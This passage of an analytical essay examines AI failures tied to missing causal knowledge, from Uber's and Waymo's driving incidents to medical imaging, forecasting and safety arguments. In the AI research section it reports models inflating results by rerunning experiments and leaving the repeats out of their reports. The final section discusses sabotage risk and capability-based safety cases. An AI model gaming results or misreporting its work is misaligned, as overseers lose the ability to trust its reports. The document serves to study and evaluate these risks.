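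The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a failure of detection does not explain her death. The wrong labels fit Marcus's criticism better. The software resembled the classifiers he wrote about in 2012, and it based much of what it assumed about an object's behaviour on the label. A person who can't tell whether a shape in the dark is a cyclist or a shopping trolley still knows that it is the same object as a second ago and that it is moving into the road.

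However, discarding the tracking history was a design decision, and engineers could reverse it without giving the software any deeper understanding of pedestrians. Uber reversed it after the crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The estimate is Uber's own, and the revision included other changes, but it suggests that much simpler knowledge than what a bicycle is for would have been enough.

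The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards where she kept her phone. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. They also criticised Uber for failing to manage the known limits of its software and for doing little to keep operators alert.

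### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Like other companies, it must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports lead to recalls, although for Waymo a recall usually means a software update.

| Report filed | Vehicles | Stated defect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus drove on too early |
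| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed but did not stop for a lane that they had detected as possibly too flooded to cross |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars stopped for police hand signals but did not stay stopped |

The school bus case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is the clearest example of a faulty planning rule. Drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and Waymo's cars did stop. But Waymo had also designed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025 it widely introduced software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being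 in the bus's way, and the car drove on past it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this, but no collisions.

Waymo changed the order of priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus came before keeping out of the way. If the order had been the only problem, the incidents should have stopped. But most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation occurred after the date of the remedy, so the agency opened an inquiry into the recall in November 2026. The NTSB is separately investigating cars that passed school buses in Austin, Texas. Neither agency has established why the later incidents happened. The original fault may have had more to do with what an extended stop arm means than Waymo's account suggests, since a bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children, not trying to get past anyone.

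Detection also worked in the flood case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty taxi that detected water it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove on at reduced speed. Someone may have set the threshold for stopping too high, or the software may have been able to recognise deep water but had no representation of what deep water does to a car. Waymo's interim remedy would help in both cases, because it kept the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

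### Driving between the cones

The freeway failures resemble the example of the cones around a trench. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents and decided in June to issue a recall.

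In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the defect to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". So a car might have detected that a lane was closed but entered it to avoid something that its rules ranked as worse. Or it might have steered between the cones as if they were ordinary obstacles, without connecting them to a closure. The updated software addressed both possibilities by recognising construction zones better, giving them higher priority, and slowing the car when it might be inside one.

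Waymo began to return its cars to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the November filing that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. The next day a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides across the country and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

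These repeated failures are some evidence that the June update taught the cars how to handle particular kinds of construction zone rather than what a closure means. But the evidence is weak without the number of freeway miles the cars drove before and after the update. Eleven incidents might be a large improvement if the cars drove much more afterwards.

The police manoeuvre tests knowledge better than another row of cones does. Patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while somebody clears debris or deals with an accident ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused when he first met one in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind because a police car swerving with its lights on was clearly not an invitation to pass. He argues that driving depends on reading other people's intentions as much as on following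 rules. One video can't show how often Waymo's cars would make this mistake, but it shows a car failing to draw a conclusion that most drivers would draw without training.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo's recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's hand signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had evidently detected the officer and responded correctly at first, but it may have treated the order as over once the officer was out of view, much as Uber's software treated Herzberg as a new object when her label changed. A human driver knows that an instruction to wait still applies when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it.

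There is little evidence that missed detection is the main explanation for these failures. The software detected Herzberg, the school buses, the flood water and the officer. Missed detection may have contributed to the freeway cases, particularly where cars drove past the closure signs in Phoenix. The most direct evidence is for faulty planning rules, which Waymo names in the school bus filing and lists as one possibility in the July filing on construction zones. Most of the failures are consistent with the software not knowing what things mean, but nobody has demonstrated this in any of them.

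A company can describe almost any lack of understanding as a wrong priority, because its engineers repair the behaviour by changing priorities. Waymo also wrote the filings itself, and in those on school buses, floods and construction zones it left blank the space on NHTSA's form for the cause of the defect. A direct test would vary the look of a scene separately from its meaning. Testers could close a lane with barrels, parked lorries or a worker waving a flag, and then set out the usual cones along an open lane. A car that only had the wrong priorities should do well once engineers correct them, while a car that had learned what typical closures look like would fail on the unusual ones.

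### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's driverless cars have a very good record on injuries. In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo chose the comparison and did the analysis, but a difference that large over so many miles is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a modest error in the figure for human drivers would not remove it.

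Lane closures barely affect this number. If comparable drivers had three injury crashes per million miles, they would have 810 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 146. The July and November filings list 24 entries into closed freeways or lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the events in the November filing, and the July filing mentions none, so they would add nothing to the 146. The entries mostly endangered workers who assumed that traffic could not reach them, and either the workers were lucky or the cars avoided them. Hogan thinks the cars avoid collisions well enough that even the attempt to pass the police would probably have ended harmlessly.

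These failures and successes are consistent if most injury crashes come from common situations, such as a driver looking away or misjudging a gap. A system that always watches in every direction can avoid many of these crashes without knowing why a crew has closed a lane. People also supply some of the knowledge that the software may lack. Waymo has withdrawn its cars from freeways and from roads likely to flood, and its June remedy allowed staff to give more remote help to cars that entered construction zones.

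Waymo's system is far more capable than Uber's was in 2018. Its low injury rate is strong evidence that it is safe on the roads and in the conditions that make up most of its mileage, but much weaker evidence that it is safe in unusual situations.

### Pneumonia detectors at a new hospital

Medical imaging has a similar problem, and here researchers could identify the misleading information. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland.

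A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same systems, meaning that it scored a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 93% of the time. On X-rays from a third system, at Indiana University, its AUC was only 0.82.

Much of the higher figure could come from recognising the hospital. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. If a random pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and a random healthy one from the NIH, the program ranks them correctly. If both come from the same place they tie, which counts as half:

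AUC = 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

This program would beat the real network's score at Indiana without examining the lungs, but it would be useless anywhere else. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital system from an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, which differs between hospitals.

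The ability to recognise a hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so. Zech and colleagues therefore also varied how much the pneumonia rates differed between the two hospital systems in the training data. A greater difference raised scores on new X-rays from the same two systems but not on those from Indiana, as one would expect if the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. However, the networks performed significantly worse at unfamiliar hospitals than at familiar ones in only three of five comparisons.

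Radiology algorithms commonly perform worse at new hospitals, though the drop is often small. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on images from outside the original source. Performance fell for 81% of them. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for about half of the algorithms, and at least 0.10 for about a quarter. The review does not establish how many of the drops came from shortcuts, since patients, scanners and labelling methods also differ between hospitals. The classifiers it covers predate the current general-purpose models.

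As with the asthma patients, the training data contained a real pattern that depended on how hospitals work. Researchers could discover this by testing at a new hospital, but not from a high score at the original hospitals.

### Mammography in Sweden

A large Swedish trial shows that image classifiers can nevertheless improve medical care. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending routine breast screening to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

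Interval cancers are cancers that appear between one screening and the next. In the trial, sensitivity is the share of all cancers that radiologists caught at screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and earlier results from the trial had shown that it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial is much stronger evidence than a test on stored images because it measured what happened when clinics used the program.

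The gain in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly ever to harm anyone, so the trial does not yet show how much women's health improved. It does show that the program let radiologists find more cancers with less reading, without a noticeable increase in interval cancers.

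Nobody has demonstrated that this program has a causal model of breast cancer, and the trial did not require one. The task is stable because a tumour looks much the same this year as last year, and labelling a picture does not change what is in the breast. The theorem that robust agents need a causal model applies only to systems that must cope with interventions, which a screening programme tries to prevent. Staff position each woman in the same few ways and take the same views, and this trial used one type of mammography machine in one country.

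The trial also supplied causal knowledge, because the researchers intervened by assigning women at random to care with or without AI. A clinic with similar patients, equipment and staff can rely on that result without knowing how the program reaches its scores.

Radiologists were a further safeguard. At least one read each mammogram, and they decided which women to call back, so the 80.5% reflects the work of the program and the radiologists together. Uber's operator was also a safeguard, but she had to watch a car that usually drove itself and react within a few seconds if it failed. A radiologist has to examine each picture and record a decision, and usually has time to look again. The radiologists in the trial were also fairly experienced.

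A clinic that uses another type of machine would lose part of this protection. D'Amour and colleagues found that their detectors of diabetic eye disease behaved alike on four types of camera but differently from one another on a fifth. That is a reason to check the program on the new machine before relying on the Swedish figures.

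## How forecasts based on missing abilities have fared

Nobody can test an AI system that does not exist yet, so people who plan for future systems have to infer what those systems will do from what today's can and cannot do. Some take success at one task as a sign that success at harder tasks will soon follow, while others take a missing ability as a sign of a lasting limit. Both kinds of inference have led forecasters to make large errors.

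### From one success to the next

Andrew Ng set out his one-second rule in an article for Harvard Business School Publishing (2016). He was describing systems that learn to turn one kind of input into one kind of output from many examples, such as tens of thousands of hours of speech with transcripts. He thought AI could take over quick judgements such as deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

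Uber's software failed at this judgement in Tempe in 2018. Waymo's cars now make it well enough to have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so Ng was right about this example, although it took years. His rule still has exceptions. Most drivers can tell within about a second that an officer weaving a patrol car across the lanes wants them to stay behind, but a Waymo car tried to overtake. A likely reason is that few training examples show police doing this.

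The rule does not cover tasks that take people longer than a second. By 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that occupy experts for weeks, although a reader of the rule could easily have concluded that such tasks were safe from automation for the time being. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has criticised the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines.

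Geoffrey Hinton made a bolder forecast in 2016, when he told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better within five years, according to Changelog's *What would it take for artificial intelligence to make real progress?*. Marcus replied in a 2022 essay that not one radiologist had been replaced. The Swedish screening trial suggests Hinton was right that networks are useful for reading medical images, but radiologists still read every mammogram in that trial.

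Doing well on tests still doesn't mean a model will do well at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two models that rank highest on its capabilities index.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that such forecasts commit what he called the "first-step fallacy". According to The Decoder's summary of Mitchell's work, he thought AI researchers had always assumed that any improvement in their programs, however small, was progress towards general intelligence. He compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. He thought the obstacle researchers failed to expect was always common sense.

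He was right that early success does not guarantee later success. Beery and colleagues found that more photographs from the same camera traps barely improved a classifier at new sites. But we cannot tell from his objection when a method will stop improving. The comparison with the monkey is persuasive because we know that trees do not reach the moon, whereas in 2012 nobody knew how far neural networks would improve. The general-purpose models of 2026 still learn by gradient descent, as the classifiers of 2012 did, although researchers have changed the training signal and greatly increased the scale. The early classifiers were therefore a step towards these models, whether or not the same approach leads to general intelligence.

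### Marcus's claims of 2012, one by one

Marcus's New Yorker article, *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), described what deep learning lacked at the time. His four claims count as forecasts only if one assumes the gaps would last.

The claim that deep learning has no way to represent causal relationships is no longer true as written. The network trained on random taxi routes represents where each move leads. GPT-6 Astra correctly explained and repaired 43% of the faulty systems in ACED, where knowledge from text could not reveal the causes. The claim still largely holds for classifiers trained only on collected photographs.

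Marcus correctly predicted that neural networks would have trouble with abstract ideas such as "identical to", but this did not turn out to be a lasting limit. His own small networks, trained to copy even numbers, could not copy odd ones, and as late as 2024 GPT-4 often treated two sets of clues differently even when both allowed the same arrangements. Models now write long mathematical proofs, which rely throughout on statements that two things are equal or stand in some other relation.

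The evidence from 2026 is strongest against his claim about logical inference. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Its model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. About 156 of the 372 came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a model cannot pass it by imitating a mathematician's style. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a model might sometimes find by searching through cases, so most required a general argument.

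The models still make mistakes when nothing checks their work. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

Marcus's claim that deep learning was "a long way" from using knowledge of what objects are and are for is harder to score because he gave no distance, but it was a reasonable estimate. Fourteen years later, models can easily state what most objects are for, but they often fail to work out what follows in a particular scene. The best models in DominoBench were right about the deciding person in only 75% of the pictures.

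So the passage holds up as a description of the systems of 2012, but Marcus's later forecasts have done worse. In *A Critical Appraisal*, he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", as he said he had anticipated in 2012, and in his 2022 essay he argued that it had hit one.

### A mathematics test that was meant to last

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because models were nearing full marks on older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its original problems, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years.

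In 2025 Epoch AI added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically by spending a few weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI had once warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

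The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. A few days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0% for most other leading models. Scores then rose quickly.

| Version of Tier 4 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% |
| Original | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 13% |
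| Original | GPT-5.4, with ten attempts at each problem | 38% |
| Corrected in June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Corrected in June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| Corrected in June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% |

The last score represents 40 of the 41 problems Epoch AI keeps private. Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning its scores can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

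Some of the rise came from changes to the test. In November 2025, Epoch AI began allowing models ten times as much text per problem because they kept running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The June 2026 revision had a larger effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, together 38% of the original 50. If all of those errors had made the official answer wrong, no model could have scored more than 62% on the original version. But the corrections can't explain the whole rise, because AI has now solved every remaining problem.

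Access to the problems doesn't explain the result either. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems, but Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%.

A model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem where the model apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

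Models do much worse on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested them on 68 open problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty, and required a proof in Lean for each. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two and four other AIs solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that success rates can't be calculated from announced successes alone, because companies rarely announce failures. OpenAI's October release did include the total number of problems, and its 372 successes out of about 4,000 give a rate of roughly 9%. These low rates do not support the claim that networks cannot perform logical inferences, since most mathematicians would also fail at most of these problems.

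### What forecasters expected

A forecaster could have gone badly wrong on Tier 4 by assuming that progress would continue in a straight line. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in October 2025, compared with three for the best model in July. At that rate of one extra problem a month, models would have reached 40 in August 2028, but they reached it almost two years earlier, in September 2026.

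Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, thinks he made this kind of mistake himself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a review of 18 months of predictions, he explains that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If the Tier 4 score had kept doubling every three months, it would have reached 100% around July 2026. That is much closer to what happened, although two scores are weak evidence of a trend.

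Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it the most, and AI experts less so. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
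| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were higher than most. The correction of FrontierMath may have helped raise the later score, but models had passed his figure before the correction.

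The largest errors concerned unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This argument from a missing ability misled him. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw such results, but Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

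The review is good evidence that most people underestimated recent models, but it covers a period of unusually fast progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and that it was not unreasonable for forecasters to expect a return to the older trend. In earlier years, people also often overestimated progress, as Hinton did in his remark about radiologists.

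Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Improving a score on a fixed test is much easier than changing how a hospital or a company works, so someone could have predicted the test scores perfectly and still been wrong about the economy.

### A research task that models failed

AI research is a natural place to look for an ability that models still lack. Many tests measure whether a model can improve something using known methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI instead asked models to invent a method as good as one that human researchers had recently published.

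The human method, SDPO, trains a language model by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper, and Epoch AI cut them off from the internet. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

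Both models also misrepresented their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, even though they had written in their working notes that this would inflate the figures. Fable 5's report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. Jaffe and Sherburn found the same weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely checked whether a result was real.

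Besides being short of ideas, the models had trouble reproducing a known method. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had probably learned about SDPO in training. It rebuilt part of the method without acknowledging it and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

These results seem to conflict with Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments more efficiently than human experts. But their tasks rewarded any improvement, and most of the submissions they examined used or combined published techniques. Current models may therefore be good at finding the best version of a known approach but poor at inventing a new one. Epoch AI's comparison is not enough to confirm this, because it involved only one human invention.

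Treating 15% as a ceiling would also be rash. Owen and Bye think AI is still far from automating AI research, but they say progress has been "exceptionally fast" and that these models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Networks that use code and proof checkers

In his 2018 essay for Nautilus, Marcus argued that AI would need to combine deep learning with symbol manipulation to overcome these limits. Symbol manipulation means following explicit rules for handling symbols, as a calculator or an ordinary computer program does.

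Many of the successes of 2026 involve such a combination. Models working on FrontierMath can write and run Python programs, and the models that produced formal proofs relied on Lean to check them. Python and Lean both follow exact rules that people wrote. Someone who shares Marcus's view can fairly say that these systems work so well because they are the hybrids he called for. DominoBench gives this argument some support, because models without access to code often failed at a short calculation that a program could have done.

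The reply is that the network learned its connection to the rules in training, including when to write a program, what to put in it and how to use the result. People did not build that connection in the way Marcus had in mind. Hinton made a similar point about language in 2018, when he said that a successful system has a great deal of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people" (quoted in an excerpt from a book by Robert Wright, Fortune, 2026). A proof checker can reject a wrong step, but the network still has to find a right one.

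The two sides agree about most of the facts and disagree partly about what counts as a hybrid. Marcus's view has been good engineering advice, since networks are more reliable when they can use exact tools, but it has been less accurate about what networks can learn. Submitting a proof to Lean does not show that the network that wrote it cannot reason, just as checking a calculation on a computer does not show that a mathematician cannot reason.

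Testing the same model with and without tools would be one way to make progress. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, made a related comparison in October. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a system that an academic team built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Most of the ability evidently came from the model. But First Proof attributes the gain to extra computing, so the result does not show how much Astra benefits from symbolic tools.

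Forecasters should ask what the whole system can do. A network that is bad at long multiplication can use a program to do it, so its weakness at arithmetic is a poor guide to what it will achieve.

### When "X is missing" is a useful forecast

Marcus's experiment with binary numbers provided a good forecast on a very small scale. The missing ability was easy to measure, because the networks either copied odd numbers correctly or did not, and the task clearly required that ability. There was also a reason why more training on even numbers would not help, which shows that adding odd numbers to the examples would end the limit.

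Many forecasts fail because nobody can measure the ability in question. "Common sense" and "real understanding" are hard to test, so a critic can always say that they are still missing. Learning from practice can be measured. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou measured how much models improve when they play a board game ten times. Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models were the first to improve substantially. People had long been right to say that models lacked this ability, and the test showed when that changed.

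Abilities may become harder to measure as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this is happening with the abilities most relevant to AI research. If a test is saturated, a lack of further improvement on it is not evidence that models have reached the limit of their abilities.

Forecasters can also easily overestimate what a task requires. The mammography program didn't need a causal model of cancer to help radiologists, and some models solved FrontierMath problems without the insight the problem writers intended. Richens and Everitt proved that one task, coping with a wide enough range of interventions, does require a causal model, but few forecasts have such a strong link between the ability and the task.

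Forecasters usually have no good reason to think that training will not supply the missing ability. Epoch AI warned that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved for decades. This forecast concerned a measurable ability, but a problem's difficulty for people is not a good reason to think that models can't be trained to solve it. François Chollet's 2017 forecast that no amount of data would enable deep learning to turn a product description into working code had the same weakness, because automatic tests can check whether code works and so give a model something to learn from. The example of the two lamps is different. Observations cannot reveal how the lamps are wired, so a forecaster can be confident that a larger network trained on the same records will not learn the wiring. But that forecast fails once someone lets the network operate a switch.

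These conditions help to judge the remaining gaps. Almost no model in ACED could repair a system whose fault had two independent causes, which is a measurable failure on a task that requires the missing ability. But this gap could close quickly, because a simulator can generate any number of such systems and grade every attempt to repair them, much as Astorga and colleagues did to train a model on causal programs.

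AI systems may take longer to learn to invent new training methods, because each attempt uses many hours of computing and luck can make a useless method look good. They may also take longer to learn to understand unusual road closures, because such closures are rare and no program can automatically judge what a road crew meant. These difficulties are reasons to expect slower progress, but not a permanent limit.

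## What the gap implies for safety arguments

Developers have to decide whether to release a system while forecasters still disagree. To decide, they need a safety argument, which is a case, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Gaps in a system's knowledge of causes and of what objects are for undermine some of these arguments and support others.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

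Suppose testers run a system on 3,000 independent cases and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

This holds only if the test cases come from the same mix as the cases in use. Suppose that 1% of real cases are of a kind missing from the tests, such as lanes that a crew has closed with parked lorries instead of cones, and that the system fails on half of them. These cases alone add

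0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%

to the failure rate, which is five times the testers' limit. Over a million uses, the system would fail at least 5,000 times, when the testers expected at most about 1,000 failures.

More tests of the same kinds do not help. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the calculated limit on the failure rate would fall to 0.01%, but the true rate would still be at least 0.5%. A random sample of 3,000 real cases would expose the problem, because a system that fails 0.5% of the time has less than a one in a million chance of passing them all. But nobody can sample conditions that do not exist yet, such as next year's scanner or an attack no one has thought of.

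The theorem linking robustness to causal models implies that a system without roughly the right causal model must do badly under some change of conditions, although that change may never happen in practice. A system with the right model might not have this weakness, but its test record would look just as clean, so ordinary testing alone cannot certify either system. This limit matters less where conditions stay nearly fixed, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

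### Limits on use, monitoring and handing over

Operators can keep a system away from untested conditions, as Waymo did when it withdrew its cars from freeways. If operators in the example could recognise and turn away 90% of the untested cases, the rest would make up about 0.1% of the cases the system still handles and would add about 0.05 percentage points to its failure rate. This works only if people can describe the dangerous cases well enough to turn them away, so they have to supply the causal knowledge that the system may lack. Turning cases away also makes the system less useful.

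Monitoring can reveal kinds of failure that nobody foresaw. At a failure rate of 0.5%, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in the first 600 uses. That is quick enough if failures are easy to see and do little damage, but not if the first one is a catastrophe. Monitoring may also miss harm that does not look like an error, as with the hypothetical radiotherapy model whose accuracy improved as its patients died sooner.

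A system can also hand difficult cases to a person. If that person caught four in five of the remaining failures, the added 0.05% would fall to 0.01%. But the system has to detect the difficult cases, and its confidence may be a poor guide, since the Claude models in DominoBench often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The person also needs enough time to act. Radiologists usually have enough, but Uber's operator barely did.

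Multiplying these fractions assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but they may not. A badly marked road closure could confuse the car's software, the engineer who decided which roads were safe, and the employee who helps the car remotely.

### Safe because it is not able enough

A very different kind of safety argument treats limited ability as a protection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed such a case for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.)

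METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. The review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

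METR could reach this conclusion without trusting the models' aims, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's work if it could, and a 1% chance that it is able to do so without getting caught. The chance of successful sabotage is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If a later model has the same aims but a 50% chance of being able to sabotage the work undetected, the risk rises to 5%, which is no longer reassuring.

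The argument has an advantage, since it is easier to test what a model can do than what it would do given the chance. But it works only if the harm requires the missing ability. Language models have trouble with faults that have two independent causes. This might hinder a long secret plan in which many things can go wrong, but it would not stop a model from writing a harmful program.

METR (2026) had reasoned this way in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed because later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone, which included a small survey of how people used the model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in that survey as a negative one.

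Evidence of inability then became harder to find. In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

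By August, Anthropic had a slightly stronger model, Model 2, for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company admitted being less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In November, METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

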